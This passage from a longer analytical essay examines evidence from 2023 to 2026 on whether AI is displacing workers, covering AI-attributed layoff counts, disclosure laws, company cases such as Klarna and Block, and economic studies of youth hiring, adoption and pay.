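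Comparing what a company tells different audiences at the same time would also help, since an honest warning should give investors, customers and legislators roughly the same probabilities and dates. A company that tells employers its product will save on staff, and tells workers it will assist them, is choosing its words to suit the listener, though both descriptions could be accurate. Internal plans would reveal more, because a company that really expects AI to do most junior office work within five years should be planning to hire few juniors itself.

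Lichtenberg recounts that in July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published his conclusion that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment and wrote that he did not expect a noticeable one within a year. A company that cared only about making its product look powerful would have had little reason to let him publish this. The finding might still be good for business, since it reassures legislators who might otherwise restrict AI.

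Even if the motives were clear, we would learn little from them about jobs. Wiener had nothing to gain from his warning and got the date wrong, while IBM's reassurances served its own interests but were closer to the truth.

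## 2023 to 2026: layoffs that employers attribute to AI

An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason. From January to November 2026, US employers announced 142,393 of them, about a fifth of all announced job cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). This total is based on the reasons employers gave for their own decisions, so it does not measure how many people AI has replaced.

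### The monthly tally

The best-known count of layoffs attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers announced and groups them by the reason the employer gave. Employers first cited AI in 2023, according to the company's *Challenger Report* (2025). Nobody verifies the reasons, and some announced cuts never happen.

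The table's totals for all reasons come from *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), and its AI figures for May and October come from *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
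| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Challenger's tally of job cuts attributed to AI was 17 times higher in November than in October. A few large employers can dominate a month's tally, so it can jump without a matching improvement in AI's ability to replace workers. In November Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Challenger counted the cuts when they were announced, while most of those jobs still existed. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, so this plan probably explains much of the jump.

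Other counts of AI-attributed layoffs differ from Challenger's. Economists at Goldman Sachs found 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, about 15,000 more than Challenger. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025; last updated October 2026) puts the number of people affected in 2026 at over 170,000. Challenger had counted about 120,000 by the end of September.

### New York's checkbox

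In New York, however, none of the more than 160 companies that filed official layoff notices in roughly the year after March 2025 reported automation as a cause, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Federal and state laws known as WARN Acts require employers to give advance notice of large layoffs. In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to its form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those who tick it have to name the technology.

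AI may have had nothing to do with those layoffs, but employers also have reasons to leave the box empty even if it did. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the checkbox as mandatory, but New York changed the form without changing the law behind it, so some employers may doubt that they have to answer. They may also be unsure whether the question covers layoffs in which AI was only one of the causes. A company that ticks the box also gains nothing by doing so and can expect questions from unions and reporters.

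Many layoffs are also too small to need a notice. New York generally requires one when an employer lays off 250 people at a site within 30 days, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the staff. An employer could therefore lay off 240 people from an office of 1,000 without telling the state. In July 2026 a nurses' union blamed AI for a cut well below the threshold, the dismissal of 12 nurses at a hospital in the Bronx, as TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reported.

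Other states have started requiring employers to disclose AI-related layoffs. Connecticut's requirement took effect in October 2026, and California's will follow in July 2027, with quarterly public summaries, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. California's law leaves the size thresholds and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), so small cuts there will still go unreported.

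### Work that AI already does

An employer that attributes layoffs to AI may mean that an AI system already does the work, or only that it expects one to. It may also be citing AI to hide another reason. The first explanation is the easiest to check, because customers and remaining staff soon notice if the system can't do the work.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the decision. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) lists CBA, HSBC, Amazon and Standard Chartered among companies that have since said AI is replacing some of their jobs.

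Klarna is a better example of AI doing real work, although people often describe it as a failure. In February 2024, the company compared its AI assistant to 700 agents. It reported that the assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, and that the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under 2. Most of Klarna's agents worked for outside contractors, so the company could use fewer of them without laying off its own employees.

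In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. Many commentators concluded that the company had given up on replacing people with AI.

By November 2025, however, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700. Klarna's workforce had fallen from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 2,907, mainly because it did not replace people who left. It added the new agents to correct its handling of difficult cases, and the assistant kept the routine ones. The rest of the reduction is harder to attribute. Siemiatkowski credits AI, but Klarna had grown too fast before 2022 and would probably have shrunk without it.

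### Cuts made in advance

In December 2025, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan asked 1,006 executives around the world whether AI had led them to cut staff. They argued in *Harvard Business Review* the following month that companies lay people off because of AI's potential, not its performance. Thirty-nine percent of the executives had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 21 percent had made large ones. A further 29 percent were hiring fewer people than usual. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had put into use.

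The comparison between 21 and 2 percent is the most useful part, because the same executives answered both questions. The 21 percent is hard to believe as a measure of AI's effect. If a fifth of American employers had made large cuts because of AI, total layoffs should have risen visibly. Instead, new claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000 a week in late 2026, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). The survey also covered other countries, and some executives may have described ordinary cuts as preparation for AI to sound far-sighted.

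Cutting a job before AI can do it can be sensible. If AI will take over the job next year, an employer saves money by not filling it this year, and spares someone from starting a career that would soon end. But the employer is guessing what AI will be able to do. It saves the money even if the guess is wrong, and the remaining staff then have to do the work.

Banks have acted on such guesses mostly by hiring fewer juniors. Debasish Patnaik, who leads McKinsey's AI consulting arm and sells banks advice about AI, told Bloomberg that banks were cutting their junior analyst classes by as much as two-thirds, according to Fortune's *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026). He also said that banks find about 62 percent of their AI talent in those classes. He does not expect banks to stop hiring graduates, because junior analysts are their only source of future managing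 directors.

Bank executives have been unusually blunt about their plans for automation. Bill Winters of Standard Chartered spoke of replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment, and later apologised. John Waldron, the president of Goldman Sachs, called employees a "human assembly line" that was well suited to automation. But banks so far mostly use AI for narrower tasks, such as summarising customers' calls and monitoring transactions.

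### Block

Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, made the largest bet of this kind. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that he would cut more than 4,000 jobs, reducing the workforce from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. He said that the business was strong and that AI tools let a much smaller team do more. The share price jumped after the announcement.

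Block had reasons other than AI to shrink. It had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and almost 13,000 four years later. Even after the cut, it employed about 50% more people than before the pandemic. Dorsey acknowledged that the company had hired too many people. In March 2025, when he laid off 931 employees, he had told staff that he was not trying to replace them with AI.

Dorsey could have sincerely changed his mind, since AI models became much better at programming in the eleven months between the two announcements. Overhiring and better AI may also both have contributed to the cuts. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 4,000 job losses were due to each, but anyone tallying layoffs by reason has to assign them to a category. In December 2026 CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, still listed Block, along with Snap and Atlassian, as a company that had made large cuts because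 of AI.

He also expected most companies to reach the same conclusion and make similar changes within a year, by February 2027. By November 2026, far fewer companies than that had done so. US employers had announced 41 percent fewer job cuts than in the same months of 2025. Much of that drop came from the federal government, which had cut heavily in 2025, but announced cuts outside government were also down by more than a fifth.

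### AI washing

AI washing means naming AI as the reason for a job cut that the employer made mainly for other reasons. This is tempting because it lets an employer appear to be ahead of its competitors instead of admitting to weak sales or overhiring.

Direct evidence that AI was not the real reason for a layoff is scarce, because the employer would have to admit it. Amazon came close to doing so after it cut about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025. Its message to staff cited AI as a reason to run the company with fewer layers. Days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the cuts were not really about money or, for the moment, AI, but about the company's culture. A count of AI-attributed layoffs would include all 14,000 jobs or none, depending on which statement it was based on.

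In *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, said her data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. The article suggests that when an employer can't say which work AI will change, its plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting. By this test, the Commonwealth Bank's announcement was better than most because the bank specified the work and the number of calls. Those details made it possible for the union to refute the announcement.

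Another reason to doubt the employers' explanation, Wilkins argues in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026), is that there is little evidence that AI makes workplaces more productive. He cites data showing that people who use AI in their jobs work 90 minutes more a day. This is weak evidence, because busy people may be more likely to use AI. Most workplace experiments find productivity gains.

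AI can also lead to layoffs without doing any of the workers' tasks. Andy Challenger, an executive at the company that runs the tally, said in April 2026 that whether or not AI was replacing particular jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. A company that spends billions on data centres may cut staff to pay for them. It would be fair to attribute such a layoff to AI, but that wouldn't show whether AI can replace the worker.

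### AI-attributed layoffs as a share of all layoffs

Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 covers 42 months. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so the total for the period is about

42 × 1.7 million = 71 million.

Employers therefore attributed about 0.3 percent of layoffs to AI. The share rose to about 0.7 percent in the period from January to October 2026, when Challenger counted about 121,000 AI-attributed cuts and there were some 17 million layoffs in total.

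Claims for unemployment benefit give a rough check. The 42 months contain about 183 weeks. At 181,000 new claims a week, the lowest figure since 1969, there would have been 33 million claims, and the AI-attributed layoffs would equal 0.6 percent of them. This estimate of all layoffs is deliberately low, so it probably overstates the AI-attributed share.

The same cuts make up a fifth of the announcements in Challenger's tally because employers announce so few of their layoffs. They announced 617,189 cuts from January to October 2026 (Blake, 2026, *List of companies laying off employees in December*), or about one for every 28 layoffs that took place. Employers that announce cuts are mostly large, and technology companies accounted for a quarter of the announced cuts in 2026. If AI accounted for a fifth of all layoffs, there would have been 3.4 million AI layoffs in those ten months, and there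 is no evidence of a number like that.

The share would be small even if Goldman's count were much too low. If employers had kept quiet about nine out of every ten layoffs that AI caused, the true number would be about 2 million, still 3 percent of the total. That would be serious for the people who lost their jobs, and it could be a large part of all job losses in a few occupations.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

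The most important omission is jobs that employers stop offering. Suppose a bank cuts its hiring of analysts from 90 a year to 30. Sixty people have to look elsewhere, but the bank has not laid anyone off, so Challenger counts nothing and New York gets no notice. Klarna reduced its workforce by nearly half in much the same way. Lichtenberg points out that Goldman's 208,000 also leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

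Goldman's economists used a model to estimate AI's total effect on employment in the affected industries. As of June 2026, they put it at a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month. Layoffs that employers attribute to AI averaged 5,000 a month over the full period, though they ran well above 11,000 in the first half of 2026. The model's estimate and the full-period average are of the same order of magnitude, which is some reassurance that neither is wildly wrong.

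Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). An employer can then truthfully blame the economy for the layoffs, even if it never refills the jobs because software now does the work. Employers already cite economic conditions more often than AI. If Briggs is right, the count of layoffs attributed to AI will be least reliable when AI is displacing the most people.

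A better count would include vacancies as well as dismissals. One New York proposal would require larger companies to report each year on positions they left unfilled because of AI. A related bill would require private employers to report AI's effects on their workforce. Its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it in August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

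### A poll of people in work

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon sought answers from workers instead of employers. He had the polling company YouGov survey 1,250 employed American adults between July 30 and August 4, 2026, and described the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3 percent said yes when asked whether they had lost a job since 2023 "due to AI, such as AI's automation of your previous job's tasks". Roughly 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion.

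About 163 million Americans were in work, so 3 percent corresponds to 4.9 million lost jobs, more than twenty times Goldman's count for almost the same period. Dixon, who calls himself a pessimist about AI, was surprised that the share was so small.

Some of the gap must be real, since the poll includes people whose employers were too small to make the news or never mentioned AI. Some is probably error, because workers seldom know why they lost a job, and someone laid off just as the company bought an AI system may well blame the system. The 3 percent also represents only about 38 people, so a few careless answers could change the result a lot. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between 2 and 4 percent.

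YouGov questioned only people with jobs, so its poll left out the people AI has hurt most, those who had lost a job to it and were still looking for another. Goldman found that they take about five weeks longer than usual to find work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Many of those who lost their jobs in May 2026, the record month for AI-attributed cuts, would still have been searching when the poll began.

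Counting unemployed people as well would raise the share from 3 percent to at most 7 percent of everyone working or looking for work. Unemployment was 4.1 percent, or about 7 million people, and the share would reach 7 percent only if all of them had lost a job to AI since 2023. If a quarter of them had, it would be just under 4 percent. These figures still leave out people who gave up looking or retired early.

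Even if the unemployed were included, the question would still cover only people who lost a job. A graduate who applied for one of the bank's sixty missing analyst posts and now works in a shop would truthfully answer no.

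## 2023 to 2026: what employment data show

Layoff counts leave out jobs that employers never offered. Researchers look for those in payroll records and household surveys, which cover hiring as well as dismissals and don't depend on the reasons employers give.

In the United States, these sources show no general shortage of work. In June 2026 unemployment was 4.2 percent, there was about one vacancy for every unemployed person, and the share of prime-age adults with jobs was near its highest level in decades, according to Lichtenberg. Most of the evidence that AI has already reduced employment is about people in their early twenties, and economists disagree about whether AI is the cause.

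### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study, by Stanford University researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. The researchers found that after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations was stable or growing. The researchers compared the young workers to the canaries that miners once used as an early warning of poisonous gas.

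A year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, extended the data to June 2026. They followed a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the ratings from "GPTs are GPTs", and compared each group's employment with its November 2022 level.

Between 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022).

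The 19 percent is a shortfall against what might have happened, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. The gap did not grow from 13 to 19 percent in a year, because only the 13 percent was adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. Without that adjustment, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025.

Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers already in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as did those in other occupations. A bank that hired fewer new analysts each year without dismissing anyone would produce this pattern. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relation to exposure, although ADP's figures cover only base pay, and bonuses and shares make up a large part of earnings in some exposed occupations. Other researchers have since found similar falls in the hiring of young workers for exposed occupations in the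 United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

The decline also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users hand tasks over to Claude or work on them with it. Using these data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that youth employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly work with Claude. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percent lower with each increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in how much users hand tasks over. The difference was about 4 percent for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40.

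The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books, which is most of what new graduates offer, more than knowledge gained from practice. Youth employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge. But those are largely the occupations that require a degree, and once the researchers accounted for that, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

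### How total employment can rise while youth hiring falls

In the same payroll data, employment grew by about 6 percent overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The decline in exposed jobs among 22- to 25-year-olds hardly affects total employment.

| 22- to 25-year-olds | Share of the age group, November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Effect on the whole age group |
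|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
| Less exposed occupations | 43% | +10% | +4 points |
| All | 100% | −2% | −2 points |

This age group makes up less than a tenth of the workers in the data. Even if it made up exactly a tenth, young people in the more exposed occupations would be 5.7 percent of all workers, and an 11 percent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only 0.6 percent. If their employment had grown by 10 percent instead, total employment would have risen by about 7 percent rather than 6.

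The unemployment rate can also stay the same while finding a job gets harder. Suppose that each month 1 percent of workers lose their jobs and 24 percent of unemployed people find one. Unemployment settles at the rate where as many people lose jobs as find them, which is 1/(1 + 24), or 4 percent. If the share losing jobs falls to 0.75 percent and the share finding them falls to 18 percent, unemployment is 0.75/(0.75 + 18), which is still 4 percent, but the average search takes a third longer.

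In occupations exposed to AI, it seems to have become harder to get a job, though people who already have one seem fairly safe. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) combines two official US surveys with measures of AI exposure and adoption. Since language models arrived, the rates at which people find jobs and switch between them have fallen further for workers with high exposure and adoption than for others.

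If employers keep hiring fewer beginners, the shortage may reach people in their late twenties, because those who did not get a first job at 23 will lack experience at 28. Payroll data that start in 2021 show early signs of this. Employment of 26- to 30-year-olds grew by 7 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In a series that starts in 2018, however, the difference is 5 points and could be due to chance.

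### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The hardest problem for all these studies is separating the effect of AI from everything else that happened to the same occupations in the same years. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google argued this explained the findings of the 2025 study. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms postpone expansion, most easily by not hiring the next group of graduates.

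To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an existing measure of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to earlier changes in interest rates. Builders' employment, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates, but their work has little exposure to AI. Before any adjustment, youth employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown by 17.9 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. After they adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates, the difference was 17.8 points.

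This measure is limited evidence against the interest-rate explanation. It comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected consultancies and software firms. The timing is stronger evidence, because the gap kept widening until at least June 2026, even though rates had peaked and come down.

Many technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, but the decline is not limited to young programmers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from the data, the gap barely changed, and it shrank only slightly when they removed technology firms.

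They also compared employment with its level before the pandemic. By mid-2020, youth employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. By November 2022 it had lost that gain and was roughly back at its 2018 and 2019 level. It has since fallen another 17 points. If firms had only been correcting for over-hiring, the decline should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level.

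The weakness in this argument is that the decline began more than two years before ChatGPT, so AI chatbots cannot have caused the early part of the decline. Critics can reasonably say that whatever did cause it may have continued after 2022, but they then need to explain why the line fell so far past its starting point.

Remote work is another possible explanation. Beginners are harder to train when they are at home, so firms that allow remote work may prefer to hire experienced people. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment to their own data and still found a gap of 15 to 17 points. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. They also defined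 junior workers by role, while Brynjolfsson's team used age.

A general slowdown in hiring could hurt young people in exposed occupations even without any cause specific to them. Many of these occupations require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. In less exposed occupations, many 24-year-olds already had jobs before hiring slowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that a similar gap appears in occupations that do not require a degree, where people start younger.

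AI may also move work abroad rather than automate it. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software can translate between languages. In American data, a call-centre job that left Ohio for this reason would look like one lost to automation, even though a person abroad would still be doing it.

Among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, and by less in states where people use it little. This difference could reflect an effect of AI, but it could also have other causes, since states with heavy use of Claude probably also have many technology firms and remote workers.

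### Education and the national surveys

Differences in education are the strongest challenge to the Stanford result. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 18 points to 9. In the data that start in 2021, it fell from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

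It is unclear whether to adjust for college. If students learned less at college during the pandemic and employers became reluctant to hire them, occupations that require a degree would have done badly for a reason unrelated to AI, and the smaller figure would be the better one. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Choosing between 18 and 9 therefore requires an assumption about what AI does, and the data alone cannot show how much of the gap is due to it.

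ADP's customers also include a larger share of large firms and manufacturers, and a smaller share of shops and restaurants, than American employers as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll data. The survey estimate was only 2 points, and the true gap may have been zero.

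The two sources agree about office industries (professional, information and financial services), where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where employment of young people in exposed jobs did slightly worse than in unexposed jobs in the payroll data and much better in the survey. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which affected the survey's totals. Young people who could not get office jobs at ADP's customers may also have found work at hospitals, schools and government agencies that are not in the payroll sample.

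That would make the problem much smaller for the country than for the firms in the study. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that their estimates within firms have become more sensitive to technical choices. Those estimates compare exposed and unexposed staff at the same employer, which rules out explanations that apply to the whole employer. They still suggest a decline, but less firmly than they seemed to in 2025.

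### New graduates

Payroll studies classify people by the job they hold, so a computing graduate who works in a shop counts as a shop worker and adds to employment in a less exposed occupation. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, instead groups graduates by the subject they studied. Employment among the most exposed new graduates was about 5 percentage points lower at the start of their careers, and their earnings were 13 percent lower. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

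The subject someone studied is a good measure for this purpose because most students chose it before they knew what AI would do to the job market. But it does not separate AI from other causes. Computing graduates, for instance, would have entered a weak market for technology jobs in 2023 even without ChatGPT.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They thought this might be the first summer when employers used AI widely enough to affect new graduates. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump or rise significantly relative to either group.

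Their result also holds when they include people who say they want a job but are not looking for one. Adding this group raises the unemployment rate of recent graduates by nearly two percentage points, but there was no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations suited to remote work, which fits Lambert and Schindler's explanation.

The Census Bureau's finding is compatible with this one. If a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects and their employment rate fell by 5 percentage points, the rate for all graduates would fall by only 1 point. The monthly survey includes few recent graduates, so a change of that size is easy to miss. A law graduate who serves coffee also counts as employed, so the unemployment rate does not reflect how much less they earn than they expected.

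### Unemployment and the mix of occupations

In July 2026 McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, compared people whose jobs contain many tasks that users hand over to Claude with people in less exposed jobs. He found that unemployment in the exposed group had not risen relative to the other group, according to Lichtenberg. If AI had been replacing people in the exposed jobs on the scale that Amodei forecast, the two groups' unemployment rates should have started to diverge.

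McCrory did find that hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs had weakened over the previous year. In a policy paper the month before, Anthropic (2026) had accepted that entry-level employment in the most exposed occupations was growing more slowly. This can easily fail to show up in McCrory's unemployment figures, because American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, and a graduate who has never had one is not counted under any occupation. His analysis is good evidence that experienced workers have not lost their jobs in large numbers, but weak evidence about people trying to start a career.

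The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, studies the share of workers in each occupation, such as programming, nursing and clerical work. Its researchers explained in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. In October 2025 they reported no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025).

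The lab repeated the exercise a year later, when AI systems were far more capable. Its analysis, dated October 14, 2026, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the spread of AI either.

This approach works well for detecting the kind of upheaval that Amodei predicted, but it cannot detect a change in who does a job. If a firm with 80 experienced programmers and 20 beginners stops hiring beginners and takes on more experienced people instead, it still has 100 programmers and the same mix of occupations. The Yale and Stanford findings therefore do not contradict each other.

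### Firms that have adopted AI

Comparing employers that use AI with similar ones that don't is a more direct test than any exposure rating. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) makes this comparison in Denmark, where employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as in the United States.

Researchers surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where AI should matter most, including software developers, journalists and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official monthly records of everyone's pay and hours. They then compared how each group's pay and hours had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so that earlier differences between the groups would not affect the result.

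In the records Humlum and Vestergaard studied, people who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar people who did not use them. But they had already earned more before chatbots existed, and the difference did not grow afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent in either direction, and found no effect even among daily users.

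The study also bears on the Stanford result. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces. If AI were causing the decline, one would expect most of it to occur at firms that had adopted AI. This is the best evidence that something else was responsible, at least until the end of 2024.

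Since then, AI has gone from answering questions to completing tasks that take a skilled person hours, and the American gap has widened. The Danish results may not apply to the newer systems.

The comparison would also be limited with any data, because it shows only how adopters differ from non-adopters. If firms that have not bought AI stop hiring juniors because their managers expect to buy it soon, and adopters cut back equally, the comparison shows no difference. Many executives say they have made cuts in anticipation of AI. About 40 percent of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had also used them, so the comparison group included many AI users.

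Humlum and Vestergaard tried to estimate such indirect effects and think they were small. The 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed at about 20 percent, which would be surprising if employers in general had been cutting back on these workers.

American executives gave similar answers. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, reported in February that 78 percent of firms used AI and that executives had seen little effect on employment. They expected AI to reduce their headcount by 1.2 percent over three years. A reduction that small would be hard to notice in a firm where far more people leave every year.

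### Why growing firms may buy more AI

One large American study found that firms hire more people after they adopt AI. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked payment records from Ramp, which provides company credit cards and bill-paying software, to Revelio Labs' data on the staff of 21,559 firms. The payment records let them measure what firms spend on AI, whereas most researchers have to rely on surveys or exposure ratings.

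The firms that spent most on AI increased their headcount by about 10 percent over the following two years, and their entry-level headcount by 12 percent. Headcount did not change significantly at firms that spent little. According to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, the heavy spenders paid an average of $33.67 per employee a month in their first three months, and the light spenders $2.78.

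The title of Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* gives the order of events accurately, but readers may take it to mean that AI caused the hiring. For example, a start-up with 50 employees might raise money from investors in January, buy AI subscriptions in February and hire five more people over the next two years. The investors' money would pay for both the subscriptions and the hiring. The start-up would have grown without AI, and might even have grown more.

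Comparing the firm with its own past does not solve this, because the firm received the money and bought the AI at about the same time. Researchers would need to study firms that bought AI for a reason unrelated to their prospects, such as a discount that a supplier gave to randomly chosen customers.

The amounts also suggest that AI spending partly reflects the kind of firm that is buying. The heavy spenders paid about $400 per employee a year, well under 1 percent of a typical salary. AI could be worth much more to a firm than it costs, but $400 per employee is a small sum to account for a tenth more staff. A firm that gives everyone the newest software probably has ambitious managers and money to spend.

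Even if AI caused these firms to grow, total employment may not have risen. A design agency that uses AI to lower its prices might hire two people, while rivals that lose business to it cut three. Still, the study shows that heavy spending on AI has not generally led firms to shrink or to stop hiring beginners. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which a company buys AI and then needs fewer people.

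### Pay

AI could also hurt workers by holding down their pay instead of taking their jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on what people do with Claude. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7 percent lower after 2023. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, conclude that employers are keeping the gains from AI.

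This is hard to accept because the effect was largest among the lowest earners, with a 24.3 percent decline for service workers, and there was no significant effect on top earners. If AI were responsible, one would expect the reverse, because people mostly use language models for well-paid office work. Low-paid Americans got unusually large raises just after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, and the smaller raises that followed may explain the result. In the ADP data, base pay differs little between occupations more and less exposed to AI.

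In Denmark, the clearest change among people who used chatbots was that more of them moved into a new occupation. Those who moved had pay growth 12 percentage points higher than other workers. AI may have helped some of them do work they had not trained for. But people often change occupation because they find a better-paid job, so much of the raise would probably have happened without AI.

### Time saved and hours worked

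Some of AI's promoters have promised that people will work less, and the Danish study is a good test of this because it has data on both time savings and hours. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and provided training, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Saving an hour a day could reduce a 40-hour week to 35 hours. The three-and-a-half-day week that Jamie Dimon predicted for the next generation would require savings of nearly two and a half hours a day.

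Recorded hours did not fall, however. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked users what they did with the time they saved, 85 percent said they spent it on other tasks. About 30 percent did more of the task they had saved time on, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure.

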